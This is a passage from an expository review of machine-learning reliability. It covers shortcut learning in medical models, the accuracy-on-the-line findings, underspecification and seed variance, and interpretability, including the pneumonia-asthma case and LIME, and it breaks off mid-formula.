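Later work at Michigan pointed to another weakness. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *NEJM AI*, found that the model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted its scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have picked up much of its information from doctors who already suspected sepsis. This shortcut can work at every hospital and still give doctors almost no warning.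 (Doctors' treatment decisions also misled a well-known model of pneumonia deaths, which rated patients with asthma as low-risk.)

### Accuracy on the line

These cases suggest that held-out accuracy is a poor guide to performance elsewhere. The main objection comes from a very large set of experiments. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. They tested each on held-out data and on data from a shifted distribution, such as newly collected photographs or satellite images from later years. Existing theory only limited how far apart the two accuracies could be, so models with equal held-out scores might have scattered widely on the new data. Instead, in most of the comparisons, the models fell close to a single line:

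$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx \alpha \, \Phi^{-1}(\text{held-out accuracy}) + \beta$$

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% so that a step from 98% to 99% is larger than a step from 50% to 51%. The constants α and β depend on the two datasets. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on a remake of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and 98.4% among 162 models on the satellite images. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line.

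If models always ranked the same on new data as on held-out data, a buyer could safely choose the one with the best held-out score. The ranking reverses in the marker example, but Miller and colleagues found no sign of a reversal on most of their datasets. Their result is good evidence that shortcuts don't usually reverse the ranking on benchmarks of this kind.

Held-out accuracy can rank models correctly and still overstate how accurate they will be on new data. If α = 1 and β = −0.5, a model with 95% held-out accuracy would get 87% on the shifted data, and one with 85% would get 70%. A hospital using the first model would expect one error in twenty and see one in eight. Miller and colleagues' models did lose accuracy in this way. Nobody can calculate β for a new hospital without some information about its data.

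Recent tests show that the losses can still be large. *OODBench* (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which process both images and text, could tell if a picture contained a given object. Most lost 20% to 30% in accuracy on pictures that two other models had both identified as unusual. A typical user would see a smaller drop, because the benchmark moves the unusual pictures out of the ordinary set and into the difficult one. *SpurAudio* (2026) varied the difficulty more gradually, using models that learn to classify sounds from one or five examples per category. Accuracy fell when the background noise no longer matched the sound's category, and fell further when it matched a wrong one.

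### Where the line breaks down

Critics of the finding have asked whether the benchmarks contain the shifts that matter. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a shortcut. Under those conditions, the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show it, which suggests that a model can use every shortcut in the training data and still do well on them. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) contrasts such benchmarks with the collapsed-lung images, where relying on the chest tube could leave a serious condition undetected.

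The audit shows that a model's good results on benchmarks made from real data are weak evidence that it avoids shortcuts. A defender of the line could argue that harmful shifts may be rare in the world because they are rare in these benchmarks. But the benchmarks weren't chosen as a random sample of deployments, so the audit can't show whether that is true.

Poor labels can also break the pattern. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can make held-out and shifted accuracy move in opposite directions. Medical datasets often take their labels from automatic readings of doctors' reports, as Zech's did, so mislabelled training data are not unusual in medicine.

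A linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on new data can also hold on average but fail for a large share of the cases. For *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 1,800 models to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays, using four public collections, and tested them on a fifth. Held-out accuracy and accuracy on the whole fifth collection had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for a subset of images with the lowest possible correlation, and found 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the total, on which it was −0.60. On these images, models with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse, and the remaining quarter produced the overall upward trend.

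A search through enough subsets will find some with unusual correlations by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. The correlation was still reversed even when the two groups had different architectures. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the method was not just selecting hard or mislabelled images. Certain disorders of the lining of the lungs were also more common among patients in the selected X-rays than in the rest.

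The size of the effect varied widely. In a dataset of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held only 6% of the images. Vision-language models not specifically trained on these datasets showed positive correlations throughout, from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness, because the models' training data may have included the public images, or both sets may differ equally from that data.

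In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The percentages match the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. A correlation of −0.3 means that models that do better on average tend to do somewhat worse on the subset, which is a much weaker claim than that the best model does worst.

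Miller and colleagues had already found a medical dataset on which the linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on new data largely disappeared. The task is to detect breast cancer that has spread, using slides of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals that stain and photograph their slides differently. Among models with 95% held-out accuracy, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. The wide range remained when the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs. Randomly altering the training images narrowed the range but did not eliminate it.

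## Underspecification: equal test scores, different behaviour

The lymph-node models with 95% held-out accuracy had different designs and training methods, which may explain why their accuracy varied so much at a new hospital. D'Amour and colleagues showed that models can also diverge when they differ only in the random numbers used in training. They attribute this to underspecification, which means that a training procedure can return many models with equal held-out accuracy but different behaviour elsewhere.

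### Models that the test cannot separate

A training procedure searches a class of possible models, written F. For a neural network, F contains one model for every setting of the network's internal numbers. The risk of a model f is its average loss on cases from the training distribution P:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

If the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is 1 minus the accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues write F* for the set of models whose risk is the lowest possible or very close to it. With ε for a difference too small to matter, this is

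$$F^* = \left\{ f \in F : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in F} R_P(g) + \varepsilon \right\}$$

Held-out data also come from P, so testing on them can show that a model belongs to F* but not which member to deploy. The procedure returns one member, and details such as the order of the training examples can determine which one. If some members meet a deployment requirement and others don't, the procedure is underspecified with respect to that requirement.

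In the 2022 journal version of the paper, D'Amour and colleagues define a pipeline as everything developers do to train and validate a model. So a team that starts checking its models on another hospital's X-rays has changed its pipeline, and the new pipeline may be less underspecified.

In the earlier scanner example, the marker was right for 95% of patients at the training hospital and the true sign for 85%, so F* excluded the rule that works everywhere. D'Amour and colleagues treat this kind of structural conflict as a separate problem from underspecification. Now suppose that the marker is also right for 85% of patients and that nothing else in the example changes. When the marker and the sign disagree, each is right half the time, so no combination of them exceeds 85%. Following the sign and following the marker are then equally accurate at the training hospital, and both rules belong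 to F*. At the new hospital, following the sign still scores 85%, while following the marker scores 50%.

In the original example, a hospital would have to give up ten points of held-out accuracy to get the rule that works everywhere. In the new example, both rules have the same held-out accuracy, so the hospital needs information besides the test score to know which one its classifier uses.

### An epidemic with two possible peaks

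D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. Let s be the share of people who can still catch the disease and i the share who are infectious. The transmission rate β is the number of people that one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Then

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\beta s i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = \beta s i - \frac{i}{D}$$

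At the start of an epidemic, nearly everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D per day. We can therefore estimate β − 1/D from early case counts, but not β or D separately.

Infections peak when each infectious person infects, on average, exactly one other, which happens when s has fallen to 1/(βD). Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives the share of people infectious at that moment:

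$$i_{\text{peak}} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

The table compares two settings that fit the same early data.

| | β = 0.6, D = 2 | β = 0.2, D = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Infectious people after 14 days, starting from 100 | about 406 | about 406 |
| People infected by each early case (βD) | 1.2 | 2 |
| Share infectious at the peak | 1.5% | 15% |

In a city of a million people, about 15,000 would be infectious at once under the first setting and 153,000 under the second. A hospital planner can't tell from two weeks of case counts which to expect. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the result depended on the value of D they started the fit with.

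This model has only two adjustable numbers, each with a plain meaning, so a model can be easy to understand and still be underspecified. A doctor who knew that patients stay infectious for about ten days could reject a fit with D = 2. But the doctor could also follow some patients to measure D, then hold it at that value before anyone fitted the model.

### Retraining with a new random seed

Neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers, so nobody can list every model in F*. Researchers can sample from it by training the same network repeatedly with a different random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the network's starting values and the order in which it processes examples. In most of their experiments, D'Amour and colleagues changed only the seed. They checked that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores, then ran stress tests of behaviour that the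 held-out test does not check.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" uses three kinds of stress test. A stratified test measures performance separately on subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test uses data from another distribution, such as blurred photographs or images from a new camera. A contrastive test changes one feature of an input, for example by replacing "he" with "she" in a sentence, and measures how the output changes.

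Their clearest result comes from 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. When the researchers heavily pixelated the pictures, average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. With 50,000 test pictures, sampling noise would account for only about 0.2 points. Thirty larger networks, first trained on some 300 million other pictures, varied less on pixelated pictures but still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on pictures with reduced contrast.

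The researchers also counted how often two copies of ResNet-50 gave the same picture different labels. On average, this happened for 16% of ImageNet pictures and 51% of pictures in ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects photographed from odd angles and in unusual places. A fairer comparison with the ObjectNet figure is 24.5%, the ImageNet figure for the categories the two collections share. Some of the remaining increase is expected because the ObjectNet pictures are harder. Two networks can disagree only when at least one is wrong, and these networks got about three-quarters of the ObjectNet pictures wrong. The pixelation result is better evidence that the seed changes how well a network performs under new conditions.

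The medical imaging results are weaker. Ten networks that detected diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina had similar AUCs on ordinary test images but diverged on images from a camera type absent from the training data. Ten networks that identified skin conditions also differed in which skin types they handled best. However, ten models give only a rough estimate of how much models vary, and some of the groups contained few images. The p-values were also exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not planned in advance to test one particular hypothesis. These results suggest that the random seed used in training can affect how well a model works for patients, but they need confirmation on larger groups.

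Contrastive tests also revealed differences in two other fields, language and medicine. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from five seeds and adapted each version to a task 20 times. The resulting 100 models had similar held-out scores but differed in their tendency to associate professions with men or women. The researchers also tested models that use hospital records to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They changed the recorded time of day and removed some laboratory tests from the records. Both features partly reflect hospital routine, and models with similar scores differed in their sensitivity to the changes.

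The genetic experiment varied the choice of genetic variants instead of the seed. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so in data from one population any of several variants can stand in for the one that affects a trait. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 risk scores for high pressure inside the eye by choosing at random among such neighbours. The scores' performance on British people correlated at only 0.135 with their performance on non-British people. A developer who picked the best score for British patients would therefore learn little about which one worked best for others. However, correlations tend to be low when models differ little on one of the two tests, so British results might still distinguish a good score from a very poor one.

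### How much of the variation is real

If two copies of a network score 94.2% and 94.6% on the same test, the higher score is usually not a good reason to prefer the second, as Jordan (2023) found in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. He trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, and split the 10,000 test pictures in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points.

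Test scores across these runs had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but Jordan estimated that the networks' true accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. Most of the apparent difference came from which particular pictures each network happened to get wrong. For classifiers with two categories, he derived a simple approximation for the variation to expect between seeds when their true accuracies are equal:

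$$\text{standard deviation} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}}$$

The formula assumes that the networks are calibrated as a group, so that among cases that 70% of them call positive, about 70% are positive. With an error rate of 5%, it gives 0.16 percentage points for 10,000 test cases and about 2 points for 60.

The networks differed more on shifted data. Across 1,000 ImageNet networks, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. This supports D'Amour and colleagues' claim that networks with equal held-out accuracy can perform differently on other data. But they found a much larger spread, 2.4 points, on pixelated pictures, so the seed evidently matters much more for some shifts than for others.

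Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted one speech recognition model to 460 hours of clearly read audiobooks, using six random seeds. They measured word error rate, roughly the share of words transcribed wrongly. The best and worst runs differed by 0.04 points on held-out audiobook recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The run that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice.

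On another set of recordings, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points across the six runs. The 95% interval calculated from a single run was only 1.76 points wide, so a developer who trained once and reported that interval would understate the uncertainty. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's effect. Before, the seed changed the fairness measures more than the design feature under study did in 23 of 30 comparisons. With the additional data, it did so in six. Ginjala and colleagues tested a single family of speech transcription models, so their figures may not apply to classifiers.

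Certified local robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input will not alter a model's answer, can vary even more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds, compared with 0.1% for ImageNet accuracy in an earlier study.

### What the seed means for one patient

Individual diagnoses can also change while average accuracy stays the same. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of each of four networks on each of five kinds of medical image, varying only the starting values of the last layer. All but two of these 1,000 models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best copy of the same network.

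Yet some patients' results depended on which copy classified their image. Across combinations of network and dataset, the share of images on which the 50 copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one that sorted blood cells, to 50%, for one that looked for cancer in breast ultrasounds. An image counts towards these figures even if only one copy differs from the rest, so two randomly chosen copies would disagree less often.

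Some of the models were probably worse than others, despite the word "equally" in the paper's title, but the test sets were too small to prove it. There were only 156 ultrasound test images, and copies of one network could differ in accuracy by as much as 16 points without the main comparison detecting a difference. A more sensitive test, which checks whether two models fail on the same cases, found more differences. For one network on abdominal scans, the main comparison could not distinguish nearly all the copies from the best one, while the more sensitive test reduced that share to 12%.

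*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) calculates how such variation affects a hospital's comparison of two products. If changing the random seed varies each model's accuracy with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, however many patients are in the test set. When one model leads by 1 point, there is still roughly a one-in-four chance that the other model's training method is better on average. In the paper's simulations, which also included sampling noise, a lead had to exceed about 3 points before a claim of superiority was reasonably safe.

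That threshold may be too high for large datasets. Sanchez and colleagues took their estimate of seed variation from studies with 16 to 188 test cases and warn that it may not apply to larger studies. Jordan's result also suggests that some of the variation measured on such small test sets is sampling noise, which the simulation may count twice.

### Stress tests, constraints and interpretability

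D'Amour and colleagues recommend that developers write down what the application requires, design stress tests for those requirements and constrain training to favour models that meet them. A developer of the eye-disease network could test every candidate on each camera the clinics use. In the epidemic example, fixing D at its measured value constrains the model so that only one value of β fits the early data.

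*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) studies a similar approach for prostate cancer, building clinicians' expectations into a risk model and comparing the effects at different degrees of underspecification. Such constraints help only to the extent that those expectations are correct.

Another remedy is to use several members of F* together. Lockfisch and colleagues combined up to ten copies of a network and accepted a diagnosis only when all of them agreed, leaving the other cases to a doctor. This made most predictions more accurate and more stable, but fewer patients received a prediction. The method could not catch errors that every copy made, and these remained common on chest X-rays. If all the copies had learned to recognize a chest tube instead of a collapsed lung, they would all make the same mistake.

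None of these remedies requires anyone to understand how a model works. Underspecification shows that developers need more information than a held-out score, and a stress test can supply it when someone knows what to test. The finding therefore doesn't establish a need for interpretability by itself. That conclusion still depends on Doshi-Velez and Kim's assumption that people who examine a model can catch its faults. (Rudin draws a different conclusion from the abundance of equally accurate models, which is that some of them may be simple enough to understand.)

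Underspecification also limits what anyone can learn by interpreting a single model. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) describes a method that searches for accurate models that rely on different features. In METABRIC, a collection of genetic data from breast cancer patients, the method found three models whose most important genes did not overlap with those of ten ordinary training runs. Retraining with new seeds may therefore reveal only a small part of F*. A researcher who studied one of the ordinary models could correctly identify the genes it used and still be wrong to conclude that accurate prediction requires them.

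## Interpretability: how reading a model could reveal what a test misses

A stress test can check only the behaviour that someone thought to test, but people who read a model might notice a fault that nobody thought to look for.

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability by what a person can understand, so whether an explanation is adequate depends on who that person is and what they need to know. A rejected loan applicant wants the reasons for one decision, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call local interpretability. Someone checking the lender for bias needs global interpretability, which means understanding the model's general patterns. A doctor at a bedside also has far less time to study an explanation than a scientist exploring a large dataset.

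### What people mean by an interpretable model

Lipton found that researchers used the word "interpretable" for several properties that don't always occur together. Three of these properties are forms of transparency, meaning that a person can understand how the model works.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation, from input to prediction, in a reasonable time. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts strokes in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It consists of seven if-then statements learned from the records of 12,586 patients, and a doctor can apply it in seconds.

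A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has a plain meaning. For example, one branch of a decision tree might cover all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model with obscure inputs is not decomposable, however simple the rest of it is.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, leads to a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. A unique solution would remove the variation between models trained with different random seeds, but it wouldn't show a hospital which features the model uses.

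Post-hoc explanations, such as heat maps or lists of similar past cases, can be informative without revealing how a model works. Lipton points out that people's explanations of their own decisions may also be post-hoc, since the process we use to explain a decision may differ from the one we used to make it.

Many researchers treat linear models and decision trees as interpretable and neural networks as black boxes. Lipton objects that size can matter more than type. A network with five inputs and three intermediate units has only 22 parameters, so a person could calculate its output by hand, but nobody could do that in reasonable time for a linear model with 4,000 inputs. The small network may still not be decomposable, because the values of its intermediate units need not correspond to anything a doctor would recognize.

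Rudin can accept this objection, because she calls interpretability "a domain-specific notion" and says it has no all-purpose definition. On her account, developers usually constrain an interpretable model's form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the subject. For tables of patient data, using few features is often a good constraint, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. A linear model with 4,000 inputs would have too many. The drawback of Rudin's flexible definition is that buyers can't tell from a model's type whether it is interpretable. They have to ask whether its users can follow it.

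Murdoch and colleagues distinguish two places where an interpretation can go wrong. Predictive accuracy, which developers usually measure on a test set, is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures the relationships the model has learned. The stroke rules are the model, so they would have perfect descriptive accuracy even if they predicted strokes badly. A heat map of a very accurate network might have poor descriptive accuracy. Murdoch and colleagues also require an interpretation to be relevant, meaning it gives a particular audience insight into its problem.

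### From reading a model to correcting it

Doshi-Velez and Kim's assumption that people can catch a model's faults by examining its reasoning combines several claims. For the examination to make a deployed model safer, all of these have to hold:

1. The description shows what the model computes.
2. A person can understand the description.
3. That person knows which of the learned relations will fail in use.
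4. Someone can then correct the model.

If an interpretability method describes a model incorrectly, it misleads the people checking the model. For example, a heat map might highlight the lungs while the network relies on a scanner's marker, and the hospital would then approve the network in the false belief that it relies on the lungs.

An accurate description of a model can still be too long to take in. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model with 4,456 terms that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. A doctor could read any one term as a graph, but the researchers accept that experts can't carefully examine thousands. They suggest sorting the terms by how much each adds to a particular patient's risk. This helps a doctor understand that patient's score, but a harmful term with a small effect on many patients could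 stay near the bottom of every list.

Someone who understands a relation that a model has learned may still misjudge it, accepting a harmful relation because it looks plausible or removing a useful one because it looks odd. For example, someone who saw that an X-ray network used the word "portable" would need to know why doctors order portable X-rays to judge whether it should.

Correction fails if nobody knows the right relation, or if the model can make the same prediction from other information. Zech's team found that most regions of an X-ray image were enough to identify the hospital, so covering the printed labels would not stop a network from recognizing it.

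### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients needed hospital care. The researchers wanted to predict each patient's probability of death so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. This would save money and spare low-risk patients the dangers of a hospital stay.

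Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The project also tried a method that learned if-then rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients.

The rule was true of the records. Doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana adds in a set of lecture slides, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The computer scientists learned the likely cause by talking to physicians, according to *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023).

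The rule was nevertheless dangerous for deciding whom to admit. Let x stand for a patient's features. The model estimated the first of these probabilities, and doctors needed the second:

$$P(\text{death} \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{death} \mid x, \, \text{do(treat at home)})$$

The "do" means that doctors impose the treatment, whatever they would usually have chosen. Suppose 9% of patients with asthma die when they get intensive care and 20% would die at home. The hospital's records reflect only the 9%. If doctors sent these patients home because of the low score, their risk of death would be 20%. The test set came from the same kind of records, so learning the rule would improve a model's test results.

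The team decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that the team could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by retraining without asthma patients, but did not know what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might rate them as low-risk and nobody would notice. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct this by changing a single weight.

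Caruana and colleagues do not report checking the networks directly. They inferred the networks' fault from the rules that another method had learned. The inference was reasonable, since a real pattern in the data can help any kind of model, but equally accurate models can rely on different features.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets. It describes 14,199 pneumonia patients with 46 features each, such as age, heart rate and blood test results, and 1,542 of the patients (10.86%) died. The researchers trained several models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Their preferred model was a generalized additive model with ten added terms for pairs of features:

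$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_{46}(x_{46}) + \sum_{(i,j) \in S} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here p is the predicted probability of death and β₀ sets the baseline. Each function f₁ to f₄₆ is a curve that gives one feature's contribution. S is the set of ten pairs, and each f_ij gives the contribution of one pair, such as age and cancer. The model adds these contributions, so a doctor can inspect each one separately. The table compares this model with four others, including two (random forests and LogitBoost) that combine many small models into one that is hard to read.

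| Model | AUC on the test set |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

These scores did not reveal the asthma problem, but the graph for asthma showed it clearly. *GAM Changer* (2021), which describes software for editing additive models, gives an asthma term of −0.2 in log-odds for a similar model. That would lower a patient's predicted risk from, for example, 10.9% to 9.1%. This small difference could move a patient below the threshold for admission.

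Caruana and colleagues suggested deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes how a physician and several researchers edited the model together, setting the effect of asthma to zero. They consider this conservative, since the true effect may well be positive, and say further experiments are needed to find out. The records could not show the right value because they came from patients in hospital.

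The group also changed the curve for age. The model gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people thirty years younger, perhaps because the data included so few patients that old. The physicians feared that very old patients would miss care they needed, so the group raised their predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients. The edited model misclassified two more patients, and accuracy fell by 0.0004. A team that accepted only edits that improved accuracy would have rejected this one.

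Caruana says the unedited model is a good one for health insurers, presumably because they want to predict what will happen under the care patients normally get. He also warns developers to keep suspect features such as asthma in the model. If they removed asthma, related features such as wheezing might still carry part of the pattern, where it would be harder to see and correct.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that this kind of editing leaves the underlying problem in place. The model predicted survival with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know about survival at home. The original researchers had openly assumed that the two would be similar for low-risk patients. The asthma rule showed that this assumption was false, and Lasko and colleagues think the later researchers should have addressed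 that instead of adjusting the terms that looked odd.

This objection seems right. Patients without asthma may also have low predicted risks because hospitals treated people like them well, and changing the asthma term doesn't correct those predictions. But Lasko and colleagues also say the case shows the value of interpretable models, because reading the model exposed the problem. The case is good evidence that reading a model can reveal a dangerous error that improves its test score. It is weaker evidence that people can then repair the model, since nobody tested the edited version on the decision it was meant to support.

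### Patterns that no clinician recognizes

The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors believed. The 2015 model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but say this needs investigation. The researchers of the 1990s had not recognized either pattern, although they had chosen logistic regression so that people could inspect the model. If their model contained these patterns, a hospital that used it after correcting only the asthma weight might have sent home some of these patients when they needed hospital care.

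Other harmful patterns may not look odd. British doctors use QRISK3, a model that estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, to help decide who should take statins. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) points out that QRISK3's developers ignored statin treatment that people began during the study period. Some people may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people later started taking statins. This could make many predictions somewhat too low without reversing the effect of any feature. A doctor who read the whole model might find nothing to object to, and might trust it more as a result. To detect the error, researchers would need to estimate what happens to people who don't take statins.

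Doctors can also be too quick to reject a surprising pattern. Intensive care plausibly explains the asthma rule, but it may not explain all of it. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* compared patients with severe sepsis in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma. Since all were in intensive care, access to it cannot explain the gap, though other differences between the groups might. If asthma or its treatment offers some protection in severe infections, part of the rule could be true even for patients at home. Until someone knows, setting the term to zero would still be sensible, because wrongly sending a patient home is usually worse than admitting one unnecessarily.

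Experts may also agree on what a pattern means but disagree about whether to change it. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists a model that gave loan applicants with almost no debt a worse score than those with a little more. Five thought the pattern made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of repaying them. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. A third left the pattern alone, and a fourth wanted to consult a finance expert first. One participant worried that whoever controls a model could "just add whatever relationship they want". The editing software records every edit and shows how it affects different groups, but Wang and colleagues accept that this can't rule out harmful changes.

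### Why a readable model still shows associations

People who understand how a model makes its predictions still don't know what would happen if they changed one of its inputs in real life. Rudin similarly distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works.

In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on which other features a model includes. The invented figures below show how this can happen. In each group, vaccination halves the risk, but most of the vaccinated people are vulnerable because of age or illness.

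| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people who catch flu | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Other people who catch flu | 4 of 200 (2%) | 36 of 900 (4%) |
| Everyone who catches flu | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

A model given only people's vaccination status would correctly predict more flu among the vaccinated, while a model also given their vulnerability would associate vaccination with less flu. Both models would be easy to read and would describe the data accurately, but anyone who took the first as advice would refuse the vaccine.

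Van Geloven and colleagues describe a real model with this problem, developed from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes medication for high blood pressure, it predicts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the prediction to 8%. The drug is unlikely to cause the extra risk. Doctors prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which itself raises the risk, and the model does not include that history.

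Adding more features can also create misleading associations. A British study of over 17 million adults during the Covid-19 pandemic found a lower risk of death from the disease among current smokers, after adjusting for many other factors, including respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause. Comparing smokers and non-smokers with the same lung health hides part of smoking's harm. The researchers warned against interpreting the result as causal, but van Geloven and colleagues report that policymakers initially thought smoking was protective, and that France almost excluded smokers from its measures to shield vulnerable people.

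To interpret a feature's effect as causal, people need to know that the model accounts for whatever influences both the feature and the outcome, that it does not adjust for the feature's consequences, and that sample selection has not distorted the relation between the feature and the outcome. Developers usually choose features because they improve prediction, so models often fail to meet these conditions. Caruana and colleagues also caution against interpreting their own graphs as causal, and the shapes of those graphs could change if someone added or removed a feature and retrained the model.

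Researchers have recently tried to build causal knowledge into models. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026) reports simulations of healthier habits, such as smoking less, in 33 models, each fitted to one hospital's data. Depending on the change, the predicted risk moved in the expected direction in only 19 to 29 of the models. It did so in all 33 once the researchers constrained the effects of these risk factors.

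In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, Zapata Gonzalez (2026) combines additive models with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In an ordinary model, a user can lower a person's smoking and leave their lung disease unchanged, even though smoking affects lung disease. Zapata Gonzalez fits a separate readable model for each variable that has causes in the graph, so a change in smoking first changes the predicted lung disease and then the predicted risk. The results depend on the graph, which nobody can fully confirm in practice. For the pneumonia patients, someone would have had to know that asthma affects where doctors send a patient, and draw that arrow.

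## Post-hoc explanations and whether they are faithful to the model

Doctors could read the pneumonia model directly. To understand a black-box model, people have to rely on a post-hoc explanation, which can misdescribe how the model reached its prediction even when the prediction is correct.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains one prediction at a time. It fits a surrogate model, which is a simpler model that imitates the outputs of a black box, and the surrogate only has to be accurate for inputs close to the case in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

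1. Split the input into parts that people recognize, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph.
2. Make many variants of the input by randomly removing words or greying out patches.
3. Run the black box on every variant and record its outputs.
4. Weight each variant by how closely it resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the parts present, using no more than a chosen number of parts.

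Let x be the original input and f(z) the black box's output for a variant z. The list z′ contains a 1 for each part that the variant keeps and a 0 for each part it lacks. LIME looks for the linear model g that minimizes

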